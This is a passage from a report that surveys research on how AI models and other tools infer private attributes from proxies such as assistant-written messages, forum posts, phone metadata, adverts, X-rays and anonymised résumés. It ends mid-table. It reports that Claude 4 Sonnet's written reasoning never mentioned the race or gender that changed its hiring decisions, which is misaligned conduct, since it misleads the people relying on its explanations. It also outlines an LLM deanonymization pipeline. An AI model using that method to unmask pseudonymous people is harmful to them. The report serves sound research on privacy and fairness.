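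People may also reveal things through text that an AI assistant writes for them. Assistants now answer emails and book travel, and many keep a memory of earlier conversations. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the recipient of a message written by an assistant could work out something private about the user.

Researchers created ten fictional users, each with a memory of ordinary facts, and added three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism or low income. An assistant then answered a routine request, such as one about a conference hotel or a company dinner. A second model saw only the reply and guessed the user's private attributes. The researchers counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without the sensitive records. They also ran every task without those records and subtracted the correct guesses from that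 run, to remove guesses that follow base rates.

The table gives the results when the researchers told the assistant not to overshare.

| Assistant | A reply names the attribute | The recipient's first guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 33.4% |

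The assistants mostly avoided writing "diabetes", but they still asked the hotel for a fridge for medication. Other replies requested less salt, which suggests high blood pressure, or a return before sundown on Friday, which suggests that the user is an observant Jew. Without the instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol named the attribute in 10.3% of cases and the recipient guessed it in 35.8%. More reasoning reduced how often the model named the attribute much more than how often the recipient guessed it.

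One variation comes close to testing an input ban. The researchers removed the attributes' names from GPT-6.1 Sol's memory but left the surrounding details. A tax record, for example, no longer mentioned type 1 diabetes but still listed insulin and glucose monitoring. With the instruction not to overshare, the recipient's first guess was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% when the memory kept the names.

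Several features of the test raise the numbers. The researchers drew five replies for each case and counted the attribute as revealed if any one of them gave it away, so the risk from a single message is lower. The recipient was a language model told to look for private attributes, whereas a busy hotel clerk may not infer anything from a request for a fridge. The distinction between naming an attribute and hinting at it is also slight. The researchers checked for a list of words, so a reply asking for a kosher meal counted as a hint because it did not contain "Jewish".

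The test also provides little evidence about false alarms. Many people ask for less salt because they prefer it, so a recipient who inferred high blood pressure from the request would often be wrong. The comparison run does not measure this error because its fictional users had no such habits.

### From a profile to a name

A firm that can identify the author of a pseudonymous account can look up that person's attributes instead of inferring them from the posts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied how well language models can identify the people behind such accounts. In outline, their system summarises what an account's posts reveal, searches for similar profiles, compares the closest candidates and then either names a match or abstains.

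The results are reported as *precision*, the proportion of named matches that are correct, and *recall*, the proportion of people with a match whom the system correctly identifies. A system that names a match only when the evidence is strong can have high precision and low recall.

In the main test, the researchers tried to connect 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on the technology forum Hacker News, among about 89,000 candidates. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matches. An adapted version of an older method, which had matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%.

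The older method needs structured data such as ratings, so it is at a disadvantage on a forum full of prose. A second test was fairer because it gave both methods the same film ratings, which a language model had extracted from Reddit comments. At 99% precision, the new system found 2.8% of users and the older one found none. Recall rose with the number of films that appeared in both sets of a user's posts. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users with one such film and 48.1% for those with at least ten.

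In a separate experiment, an AI agent with web access received descriptions of 338 Hacker News users and correctly named 226 of them, with 90% precision, for $1 to $4 each. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published after removing some personal details, though the researchers could check those matches only by hand.

The recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. The researchers needed matches they could verify, so they chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, then removed the links and other direct identifiers themselves. These users had little reason to be careful about what they wrote. In the Reddit tests, the researchers split each person's history into two "accounts", which probably resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one would.

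Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real cases even if recall does not. This matters because precision falls when few accounts have a match. In one simulation where only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of the system still found about 9% of the users who had one, at 90% precision. This recall is low, but on a large site it could still mean many people.

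Training data may have helped, since most models' training text probably includes Hacker News and Reddit. The researchers argue that memory alone cannot explain the results, because letting the model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% in the LinkedIn test. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model can also reason about facts it remembers.

The researchers doubt that AI companies can detect and block this use, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise a text, search a collection or rank some options. A single request may not show that the purpose is to unmask someone.

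### Emotion from words alone

Emotions change from minute to minute, so an employer can't look them up. If an employer may not analyse voices but may, on the Commission's reading, analyse the words of messages, the important question is how much less accurate inferences from words alone are. The most direct tests compare accuracy on the same recordings with and without the voice.

In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) gave an OpenAI audio model either a transcript alone or a transcript with the recording, and tried two prompts. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested several models on words alone, voice alone and both together. The last row of the table shows Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on a task where always choosing the most common emotion would score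 27%.

| Recordings | Words alone | Voice alone | Words and voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acted sentences written to express an emotion (Jing and Laban) | 81–85% | – | 87–91% |
| Dialogue from the sitcom *Friends* (Jing and Laban) | 60–61% | – | 54–58% |
| Speech whose words and tone broadly agree (Chen and colleagues) | 39% | 38% | 40% |

Without the voice, the model scored 3 to 9 percentage points lower on the acted sentences, depending on the prompt. The test set had only about 130 clips, so a 3-point difference is three or four clips. On *Friends*, the model scored 2 to 7 points higher without the voice. In the last row, the voice added about one point.

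Other work also finds that text compares well with audio and video for inferring emotion. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), text scored 54.8%, video 55.6% and audio 47.2%, and combining two of them improved the result. In *Multimodal Emotion Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization and VAD-Aware Audio Modeling* (2026), predictions of the intensity of emotional mimicry had a correlation of 0.46 with the true values when made from text, compared with 0.36 for audio and less for video.

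Current models interpret voices poorly, so the small loss from dropping the voice doesn't show that it contains little information. Chen and colleagues also used recordings of neutral sentences, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken in different emotional tones, so that the words gave no clue to the emotion. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 35% of the emotions from the recording and 42% when it also had the transcript. Always choosing the most common emotion would have scored 17%. Given both inputs, the other models did worse than Gemini. In *Friends*, hearing the voice lowered overall accuracy, but it corrected a misleading transcript in almost a quarter of the lines whose words and tone conflicted. If models interpreted voices better, a ban on voice analysis would deprive employers of more information and so protect employees more.

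Sarcastic words can mislead a model about what the speaker feels. In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 620 clips in which the words suggest the opposite of the speaker's feelings, and asked models whether the sentiment was positive or negative. A model given only the transcript got 5.5% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Three models given the silent video became 46 to 53 percentage points less accurate when they also received the transcript, because they followed the words. The researchers had chosen clips that text-only models misread, so the 5.5% is a worst case, not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary speech.

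The accuracy figures also depend on labels that may not record what anyone felt. For the acted sentences, the correct answer is the emotion the script called for, and the speakers in *Friends* are actors too. Wang and colleagues had three people judge each clip, and their agreement was fairly good, at 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But that figure covers only the 900 clips that passed the judges' check, out of the 1,337 they reviewed, so agreement on ordinary clips would probably be lower. A tool that scores 60% on such labels agrees with observers 60% of the time, but it may be right less often about what an employee feels.

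None of these tests used workplace messages. Call-centre employees often have to stay polite to angry customers, so their words on calls may be closer to "It's eleven o'clock" than to a line written to express fury. A ban on voice analysis could then protect them quite well during calls, even if software can easily detect their irritation in a message to a colleague.

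## Inferring attributes from metadata, behaviour and other sensors

*Metadata* is data about a communication or action other than its content. For example, a phone company's log may show that a customer called a cardiologist at 9:04 and stayed on the line for six minutes, but not what either of them said. Metadata can reveal a person's health, religion, politics or sexual orientation. So can the hours at which someone uses an app, or data from sensors that laws on faces and voices do not mention.

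### Phone calls and places

In 2016, US law let government agencies obtain phone metadata without a warrant but protected the content of calls more strictly. According to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016), one reason was an assumption that nobody could infer specific sensitive details from metadata.

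Stanford researchers Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell studied what phone metadata can reveal about people. Their app collected the phone logs of more than 800 volunteers, which recorded over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. An analyst can look up each number in a public directory and consider why someone would call it. One volunteer had called a cardiologist, a pharmacy and a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats, and so probably had an irregular heartbeat. Even if a law had required the cardiologist's number to be removed from the log, the hotline call would still have suggested the condition.

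Mayer and Mutchler (2014) had earlier published results from the first 546 participants, in *MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata*. The researchers could identify the owners of only 18% of the 33,688 numbers in the logs. Even so, 57% of participants had at least one call with a health service, 8% with a religious organisation and 4% with a politician or campaign.

The researchers could check their guesses about religion against Facebook profiles. They assumed that people belong to the religion whose organisations they call most, and were right for 11 of 15 participants, or 73%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly 90%. They also didn't report how often they would have been right by always guessing the most common religion, which might have done as well.

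The medical cases are more striking. They show that such inferences are possible, but not how often they are right. The researchers confirmed the heart condition from public sources. They chose not to contact another participant, whose calls to neurologists and a hotline for a multiple sclerosis drug suggested that disease, though someone looking after a parent may make the same calls.

Mobile phone records also show roughly where people are. *Expanding the attack surface* (2022) explains that a call record typically includes the antenna that each phone was using. In its data on half a million people, each person left about 51 records a week. The place where a phone stays overnight is usually its owner's home, and regular visits to a clinic or a mosque suggest something about the owner's health or religion. Companies sell location data like this. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took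 action against Gravy Analytics, which had sold location data from about a billion devices, including visits to medical offices and places of worship.

Deleting names from location data gives limited protection. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) reports that knowing only the most visited place singled out almost none of the frequent callers, while knowing the top two singled out 17% and the top three 49%. *openPDS* (2014) cites a finding that four approximate points in place and time could be enough to re-identify people in data sets covering millions. An attacker has to know those places from another source, but an employer, for example, already knows where its staff live and work.

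### Page likes and advertisements

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied the Facebook pages that 58,466 American volunteers had "liked". They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, then compressed the columns into 100 components. Each component is a weighted mixture of Likes that tend to occur together. To predict age, the model adds up a person's components:

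age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

C₁ to C₁₀₀ are the person's scores on the components, and the researchers fitted α and the β weights using data from users whose age they knew. They used logistic regression for yes-or-no attributes, with only 30 components for a few of these, including sexual orientation.

The model distinguished African Americans from white Americans with a score of 0.95, men from women with 0.93, gay from straight men with 0.88, Democrats from Republicans with 0.85, Christians from Muslims with 0.82, and lesbian from straight women with 0.75. Predicted age correlated with actual age at 0.75.

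Each of these scores is an *AUC*, or area under the curve. The paper's summary describes them as the percentage of cases the model got right, which is easy to misread. A score of 0.88 means that, given one gay man and one straight man picked at random, the model has an 88% chance of giving the gay man the higher score. Guessing would score 0.5. Always answering "Christian" in the religion test would score the same, even though that answer would be right for 90% of those users.

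A model with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms. The researchers labelled 4.3% of the men as gay. A model with an AUC of 0.88 could, for example, flag 65% of gay men and 10% of straight men. Among 1,000 men, it would flag 28 of the 43 gay men and 96 of the 957 straight men, so more than three quarters of the men it flagged would be straight. Such a model is accurate enough for an advertiser, who loses little by showing an advert to the wrong person, but it would be dangerous in a country that prosecutes gay men.

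Fewer than 5% of the gay users in the study had liked explicitly gay pages such as "Being Gay", and the model relied mainly on popular pages that were weaker evidence, such as "Britney Spears" and "Desperate Housewives". A law that barred firms from using the explicit pages would have left most of the model's evidence in place. Liking a page about curly fries was one of the best predictors of high intelligence, so lawmakers could hardly have listed the other revealing pages in advance.

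Except for race, the labels came from people who had filled in the relevant field on their profiles. The inference matters most for people who keep their sexual orientation private, and they may like different pages from those who disclose it. The researchers judged race from users' profile pictures, so the 0.95 measures agreement with their judgement.

In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, stopped letting advertisers target people through categories related to health causes, religious practices, political beliefs or sexual orientation. But its software still chooses who sees each advert partly by predicting who will respond, so the adverts people see remain correlated with their private attributes.

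*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an outsider could infer those attributes from the adverts. The study used 435,000 adverts shown to 891 Australian Facebook users, who donated them through a browser plug-in. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advert in words. It then used the descriptions from one browsing session, usually a few dozen adverts at most, to predict six attributes of the user.

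From a single session the model correctly guessed the user's preferred party 35% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. That is a real signal, but it is too weak to support the paper's claim that models can "accurately reconstruct" such attributes in the case of party preference. Overall the model matched or beat human annotators at 1/223 of the cost. Shopping and ad-blocking extensions often have permission to read the pages their users visit, so at this cost their makers could build rough profiles of all their users without any data from Meta.

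### What a phone gives to an app

Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, built an app that asked 465 Americans for access to their contacts, calendar, current location and photos. The researchers used two open-weight models from Meta to look for sensitive facts in this data, then showed each participant five of the conclusions.

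Participants rated 48.8% of the conclusions accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. Some conclusions needed hardly any inference, such as concluding that someone was pregnant from a calendar entry for an ultrasound. Others relied on proxies. The models inferred that one user was a Mormon from the names of organisations in the contact list, and that another was a Democrat from how the neighbourhood voted.

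A third of the errors were about income. The models often assumed that people earn as much as their neighbours, just as the bank's model in the loan example treated every northern applicant as an average northerner. In another 12% of errors, the models attached a true fact to the wrong person, such as a husband's income to his wife. The participants were poorer than Americans in general, which probably made the mistakes about income more common.

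The researchers call their accuracy figure a lower bound because an advertising company would have more data and better models. But two features of the test raise the score. The system drafted many conclusions and kept those it considered most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, so the score does not describe its average guess. Some conclusions were also vague enough to fit many people, such as that the user was a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income.

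Radway and colleagues compare their result with the 24.4% accuracy that an earlier study found for data brokers. But the brokers had to name each person's sex and age group, while the app could choose which facts to guess.

### Typing rhythm and hours of use

The way a person types can supply information even if nobody reads the words. Software can record when they press and release each key, then calculate how long they hold it and how long they take to reach the next. The pattern of these intervals differs between people. *A Review of Several Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2025) points out that this requires only an ordinary keyboard, so a website can do it remotely.

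Typing rhythm is mainly used to check that the person typing is the owner of an account. Success at this task does not imply success at inferring age or mood. Under the EU's AI Act, typing rhythm can count as biometric data in either use.

The hours at which someone uses a service are much cruder evidence than typing rhythm, but any online service already has them. OpenAI uses them to estimate whether ChatGPT users are under 18. The more obvious inputs are a date of birth, which children can lie about, and an identity document or a face, which many adults do not want to provide.

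When OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT in January, its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) said that the system used the age of the account, the usual times of activity, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that a person talks about. The prediction can override a stated date of birth, and it can change, so an account that began in the adult version may later move to the teenage version. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the teenage version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings.

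The system makes mistakes in both directions. The Decoder, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the system classified about 12% of minors as adults, which would be 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI says it keeps refining the model, so the rate may have changed since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given the teenage version. For example, a teacher who often asks about homework might well be mistaken for a pupil.

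OpenAI has not said what share of adults the system misclassifies. Without that figure, the 12% means little, because a system could catch every minor by treating everyone as a minor. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and that the system misses 12% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 88 minors and 45 adults, so about a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults. OpenAI accepts some of these errors by choosing the teenage version when the user's age is uncertain.

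An adult who wants to correct the mistake must send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. The system therefore relies on behaviour instead of a face for most users, but those it misjudges have to hand over more sensitive data than it originally used.

### Gait and Wi-Fi signals

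Software can recognise people on video without using their faces. Gait recognition software usually reduces a video to outlines or joint positions, then measures features such as stride length and arm swing. Body shape and height can also help identify someone. Unlike face recognition, these methods can work from behind or at a distance, which would be useful to a police force barred from using face recognition.

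Wi-Fi can also identify people without a camera. The human body absorbs and reflects radio waves, so a person walking between a router and a laptop changes the signal the laptop receives. The changes depend on the person's size, shape and movement. A model trained on labelled recordings of several people can learn to recognise each of them from these changes, even if they aren't carrying a phone.

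Accuracy figures for these methods mean little without the size of the group and the conditions of the test. Random guessing would identify the right person 10% of the time in a group of ten, but 0.01% of the time in a group of 10,000. If the training and test recordings come from the same room on the same day, the model may also be recognising a coat, a pair of shoes or the position of the furniture. A high score among a few volunteers in a laboratory would show that a system could tell the members of a household apart, but not that it could find a stranger in a railway station.

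Recognising people by gait or Wi-Fi would be a poor way to avoid the EU's rules on biometric data. Gait is on the Commission's list, and a Wi-Fi system that recognises people by their bodies probably also processes physical or behavioural characteristics. A law that mentions only face recognition would not cover either method.

### Race in X-rays

AI models can predict a patient's self-reported race from X-rays, which doctors do not expect to show it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to do this using three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 people. The models' AUC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on new images from the collection they had trained on and at least 0.91 on images from the other collections, so they had not merely learned patterns specific to one hospital. The AUC was 0.91 for hand X-rays and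 0.81 for mammograms. According to *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*, radiologists do no better than chance at this task.

The researchers then looked for a simple proxy that could explain the result. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the images gave at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached 0.65, far below the scores of the models that used the images. Hiding the brightest areas, where bone appears, left the AUC at about 0.95.

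They also degraded the images to see when the signal would disappear:

| Change to the chest X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Resolution of 160 × 160 pixels or more | Above 0.95 |
| Added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.64–0.72 |
| Covering the regions that the model appeared to rely on | 0.67 or more |
| Resolution of 4 × 4 pixels | Slightly above chance |

In most cases one ninth of an image was almost as informative as the whole. In another test the researchers filtered out the broad shapes and kept only fine texture. The models still did well on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays.

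This is an extreme case of redundant encoding. A regulator could at least read a list of Facebook Likes, but nobody knows which part of the X-ray carries the information, so nobody can write a rule to remove it. Enough blurring would weaken the signal but probably also make the X-ray useless for diagnosis.

Two results are reasons for some caution about the size of the effect. When the researchers trained a model on a set in which every racial group had the same mix of diseases, its AUC fell to 0.75. Disease may explain more than it appeared to in the other tests, or the balanced set may have contained fewer images. An earlier study of 1,296 chest X-rays from another institution had found an AUC of only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that that study's training method could explain the difference, but they had no access to its data.

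The researchers also left out Hispanic and Native American patients, because the records were inconsistent or the groups too small. They trained their models specifically to recognise race. A model trained to find pneumonia receives the same information but may not use it.

### Where someone took a photo

Phones often store the coordinates of a photo in the image file. Radway and colleagues' app took the most common coordinates in a user's photos as that person's home. A website can delete the coordinates before it publishes a photo, but the picture may still show a road sign, or a style of lamp post or type of tree found only in certain regions.

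In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which can reason about an image in steps, for example by enlarging a blurred shop sign and checking whether its language fits the road markings. People soon began using them to guess where photos were taken. This used to take an enthusiast with a good memory for street scenes, but now anyone can upload a picture and ask. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) lists precise location guesses from seemingly anonymous photos among the privacy risks of language models.

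Individual successes do not show how often the models are wrong. A fair test would use new photos of ordinary places, because a model's training data may include many pictures of a famous square. It would also measure how often the model finds the right country separately from how often it finds the right street, since only the street would help a stalker. Mireshghallah and Li found little research on risks of this kind. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025, and 92% dealt with models memorising their training data or with protecting chats from direct leaks. The remaining 8% covered inferring attributes, leaks through AI agents and gathering scattered facts about a person.

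### Accuracy and weaknesses compared

The studies measured different things, so the figures below cannot be ranked against each other. Even the two AUCs for race are not comparable, because the Facebook study separated two groups and the chest X-ray models distinguished three.

| Attribute | Obvious input | Substitute | Measured accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | The person's own statement | Phone calls (Mayer and Mutchler) | 11 of 15 people | Tiny sample, no comparison with guessing |
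| Identity | Name | Three most visited places (*Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*) | 49% of frequent callers singled out | The attacker must already know the places |
| Sexual orientation of men | The person's own statement | Facebook Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | AUC 0.88 | Only men who had filled in that part of their profile |
| Race | Face or own statement | Facebook Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | AUC 0.95 | Researchers judged race from profile pictures |
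| Preferred party | The person's own statement | Adverts from one session (Chen, Tag and colleagues) | 35%, against 20% by chance | Volunteers from one country |
| Various private facts | Asking the person | Contacts, calendar, location and photos (Radway and colleagues) | 48.8% rated accurate | The system chose what to guess, and some guesses were vague |
| Being under 18 | Identity document or face | Use of ChatGPT (The Decoder) | About 12% of minors missed | No error rate for adults |
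| Race | Face or own statement | X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues) | AUC 0.91–0.99 | Some groups left out, and disease may explain part of the result |

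## Whether models act on what they can infer

Most of the accuracy figures for posts, phone records and images come from tests in which researchers asked or trained a model to guess an attribute. Employers and banks ask models other questions, such as whom to interview or who will default. A model might not use an attribute it can infer, so claims about these decisions need separate evidence.

Researchers can show that a model can infer an attribute just by testing it on people whose attribute they know and comparing its accuracy with guessing. To show that a clue to the attribute changes the model's decisions, they need applications that differ only in that clue. Even then, the reason for a difference may be unclear. A model that marks down an applicant who volunteers at a mosque may be reacting to the applicant's religion, or it may rate that kind of volunteering as poor experience for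 the job. Researchers have to vary religion and the type of volunteering separately, or change how the model represents religion, to find out which. Tests on invented applications also can't show how often real people lose out. Measuring that requires records from an actual employer or lender.

### Clues in résumés without names

Many employers remove names from résumés before people or software assess them. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what the remaining details reveal in Singapore. The researchers collected 100 job advertisements and had a language model write one résumé for each. They then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that they associated with men or women of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian ethnicity. Some versions listed Mandarin, for example, and others a robotics club, baking or volunteering at a mosque. They made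 five variations for each of the eight groups, so with the original there were 41 résumés per job and 4,100 in all.

The researchers measured how well models could guess gender and ethnicity with a score called *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 50 of 100 résumés belong to women, and a model labels 60 as female, including 45 of those 50. Precision is 75% (45 of 60), recall is 90% (45 of 50), and F1 is 0.82. The researchers calculated F1 for each group and averaged the results, so a model that called everyone female would score 0.33. Tossing a coin would score about 0.5.

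The table shows the results for one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, as the researchers added more details.

| Details on the résumé | F1 for gender | F1 for ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Languages | 0.47 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 | 0.97–0.99 |
| All four | 0.98 | 0.97 |

One line about languages was enough to reveal ethnicity. Gender became apparent gradually, as in the earlier example of eight weak signals. The researchers always added the details in the same order, so the table doesn't show how much a detail such as hobbies would reveal on its own.

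With all four details, the models tested scored between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender and at least 0.92 for ethnicity. Human volunteers did equally well. But the researchers had used stereotypes to choose the details and told the models to guess from stereotypes, so the scores show that the models and researchers share these stereotypes. The scores would be lower for real applicants, who often don't fit the stereotypes (many women join robotics clubs, for example).

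The clues were much fainter in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (Leininger, Veit and colleagues, 2026), a study of German résumés. The researchers took 30 real, anonymous profiles from a job-matching company, combined each with 40 German or Turkish names, and asked language models to write the résumés. They then deleted the names and contact details and replaced feminine job titles, so that *Beraterin*, a female consultant, became *Berater*. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to guess from the remaining words whether the original name was a man's or a woman's.

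The classifier was right for 82.5% of the résumés from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% of those from a smaller open-weight model, Qwen 3 8B. Guessing would be right half the time. The best clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. GPT-4o-mini tended to call men *Fachmann*. The neutralising step changed *Fachmann* to *Fach-mann/-frau* but did not change *Fachkraft*, so the difference remained. Replacing all these words with a single term would have removed the strongest clue, although the classifier also used others.

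The same method barely distinguished Turkish names from German ones. Its accuracy was 50% to 52% for those three models and never exceeded 57% for the other sizes and settings of Qwen the researchers tested. A more powerful classifier might have detected more, since this one treated each word separately.

Leininger and colleagues point out that their results are not evidence of discrimination, because no model in the study made a hiring decision. The clues also came from résumés written by models that had been given each applicant's name. An applicant who uses AI can avoid this by leaving the name out of the request.

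### From clues to hiring decisions

Tan and colleagues did test decisions, using two tests in which 18 models acted as hiring managers. In one test, the model compared each altered résumé with the original and chose the better candidate or declared a tie. In the other, it scored all 41 résumés for a job from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group had a résumé with the top score.

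The gap between the most and least successful groups averaged 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 points in the scoring. Some gap between the best and worst of eight groups would arise by chance, so the order of the groups is better evidence than the size of the gap. That order was fairly consistent across models. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3 out of 8 in the comparisons and 2.3 in the scoring. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons, and Malay women did worst in the scoring.

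The effect of gender was less clear. In the scoring, men ranked above women in every ethnic group. In the comparisons, men ranked above women in the Chinese and Caucasian groups but below women in the Indian and Malay groups.

Résumés for all four ethnic groups won more than half of their comparisons, because the models generally chose résumés that mentioned languages and hobbies over those that did not. In occupations without a strong gender imbalance, for example, Chinese versions beat the original 64.8% of the time and Indian versions 58.0%. Indian candidates were at a disadvantage because the same kind of information helped them less.

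A model might favour a robotics club because it suggests technical skill. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with four models, using résumés that differed from the original only in the line about languages. The Chinese version did best with all four models. Its lead over the version that did worst was under one percentage point for a small Mistral model but 13 points for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

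This test removes the problem of the robotics club, but some ambiguity remains. Although the researchers had excluded advertisements that required a particular language, Mandarin could still be useful at work in a country where about three quarters of residents are Chinese. The models clearly acted on a clue to ethnicity, but they may have favoured Mandarin as a job skill without treating it as a sign of ethnicity. A Malay applicant is worse off either way, but the distinction could matter under a law that forbids inferring ethnicity.

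Asking the models to explain their decisions made little difference. When they had to give two or three sentences of reasons first, the average gap rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in the comparisons and from 6.3 to 7.2 in the scoring. But the gap shrank for about half of the models and grew for the others, and none of the four statistical tests showed a consistent effect. The warning in the paper's summary that explanations "may amplify bias" is true of only some models.

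Tan and colleagues caution that they deliberately chose stereotyped details, so their figures measure how vulnerable the models are to obvious clues, not how often employers discriminate. A real résumé might contain one such clue or none, and some of its clues might be misleading.

### Removing race inside the model

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) came closer to showing why a model responds to a clue. Karvonen and Marks took real résumés without names and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard in Washington or Morehouse in Atlanta) or predominantly white (Georgetown in Washington or Emory in Atlanta). The researchers chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities to keep other differences small.

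Four open-weight models then decided whom to interview for a job at Meta. Their instructions described the company's culture and told them not to discriminate. The models still favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Across this test and another for a highly selective job, the gap in interview rates was as large as 7.6 percentage points.

So far this is the same kind of evidence as the Mandarin test, because a college also indicates prestige, region and academic focus. So the researchers changed the model. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. A concept such as race often corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. Karvonen and Marks located that direction using a separate set of invented scenarios, in which names or pronouns signalled each person's race and gender. They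 averaged the activations for Black people and for white people, then subtracted one average from the other.

While the model read the résumés, they adjusted its activations so that every candidate had the same value along that direction:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here v is the original list of activations, u is the race direction, and ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v points along u. The target b is halfway between the two groups' averages. If those averages are 3 and −1, b is 1. If the résumé with Howard has a value of 2.5 and the one with Georgetown has −0.5, the edit sets both to 1 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. The researchers made this change at every word and every layer of the model, and did the same for gender.

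After the edit, the gaps in the two tests were typically below 2.5 points. Changing the information about race changed the decisions, which is better evidence that the models used race than a correlation between race and the activations would be. A correlation would show only that the information was present, and it might not have affected the decisions. The researchers had also learned the direction from people's names, without using any college names, so removing it should have made little difference if the models had responded only to the colleges' prestige or location.

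The argument isn't conclusive. Names suggest social class as well as race, so the direction may have captured some of both, and the researchers concede that they cannot prove race was the only reason for the original gap. An edit could also reduce bias by damaging the model, though there was little sign of that. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points, and in situations where the models had shown no bias, the share of candidates they accepted changed by at most 1.8 points.

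Whether a model acts on race can depend on details of the task unrelated to race. In tests that used names, the open-weight models showed gaps of less than 2 points when the instructions were simple. Adding the description of Meta raised the gap for one of them, Mistral Small, to 11 points. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the instructions also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who found no bias with one set of instructions would therefore learn little about whether the model would be biased with another.

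All the significant gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing Meta's remarks about diversity from the instructions did not change this. The models' explanations never revealed this pattern. The researchers examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the signal of race or gender changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

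### Stated gender and gendered wording

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a bias in favour of men in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They gave each of 2,484 public résumés twelve identities, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, without changing the work history, education or skills. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with training in fairness. Every model's average estimate was higher for the male versions in both roles, by $756 to $2,715 a year, or about 1% to 3%.

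This result alone does not show how models respond to proxies, because the résumés stated each person's gender through a name, a title and pronouns. But the versions also differed in wording, so a man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman "empathetic" and a "people manager". To separate the effect of wording from that of stated gender, the researchers tested four of the models on 300 résumés, giving some men the female wording and some women the male wording. The table shows how much each change raised the estimated salary.

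| Model | Male name, title and pronouns: recruiter | Same: senior expert | Male wording: recruiter | Same: senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4%* | −0.2%* | 1.0% | 1.5% |
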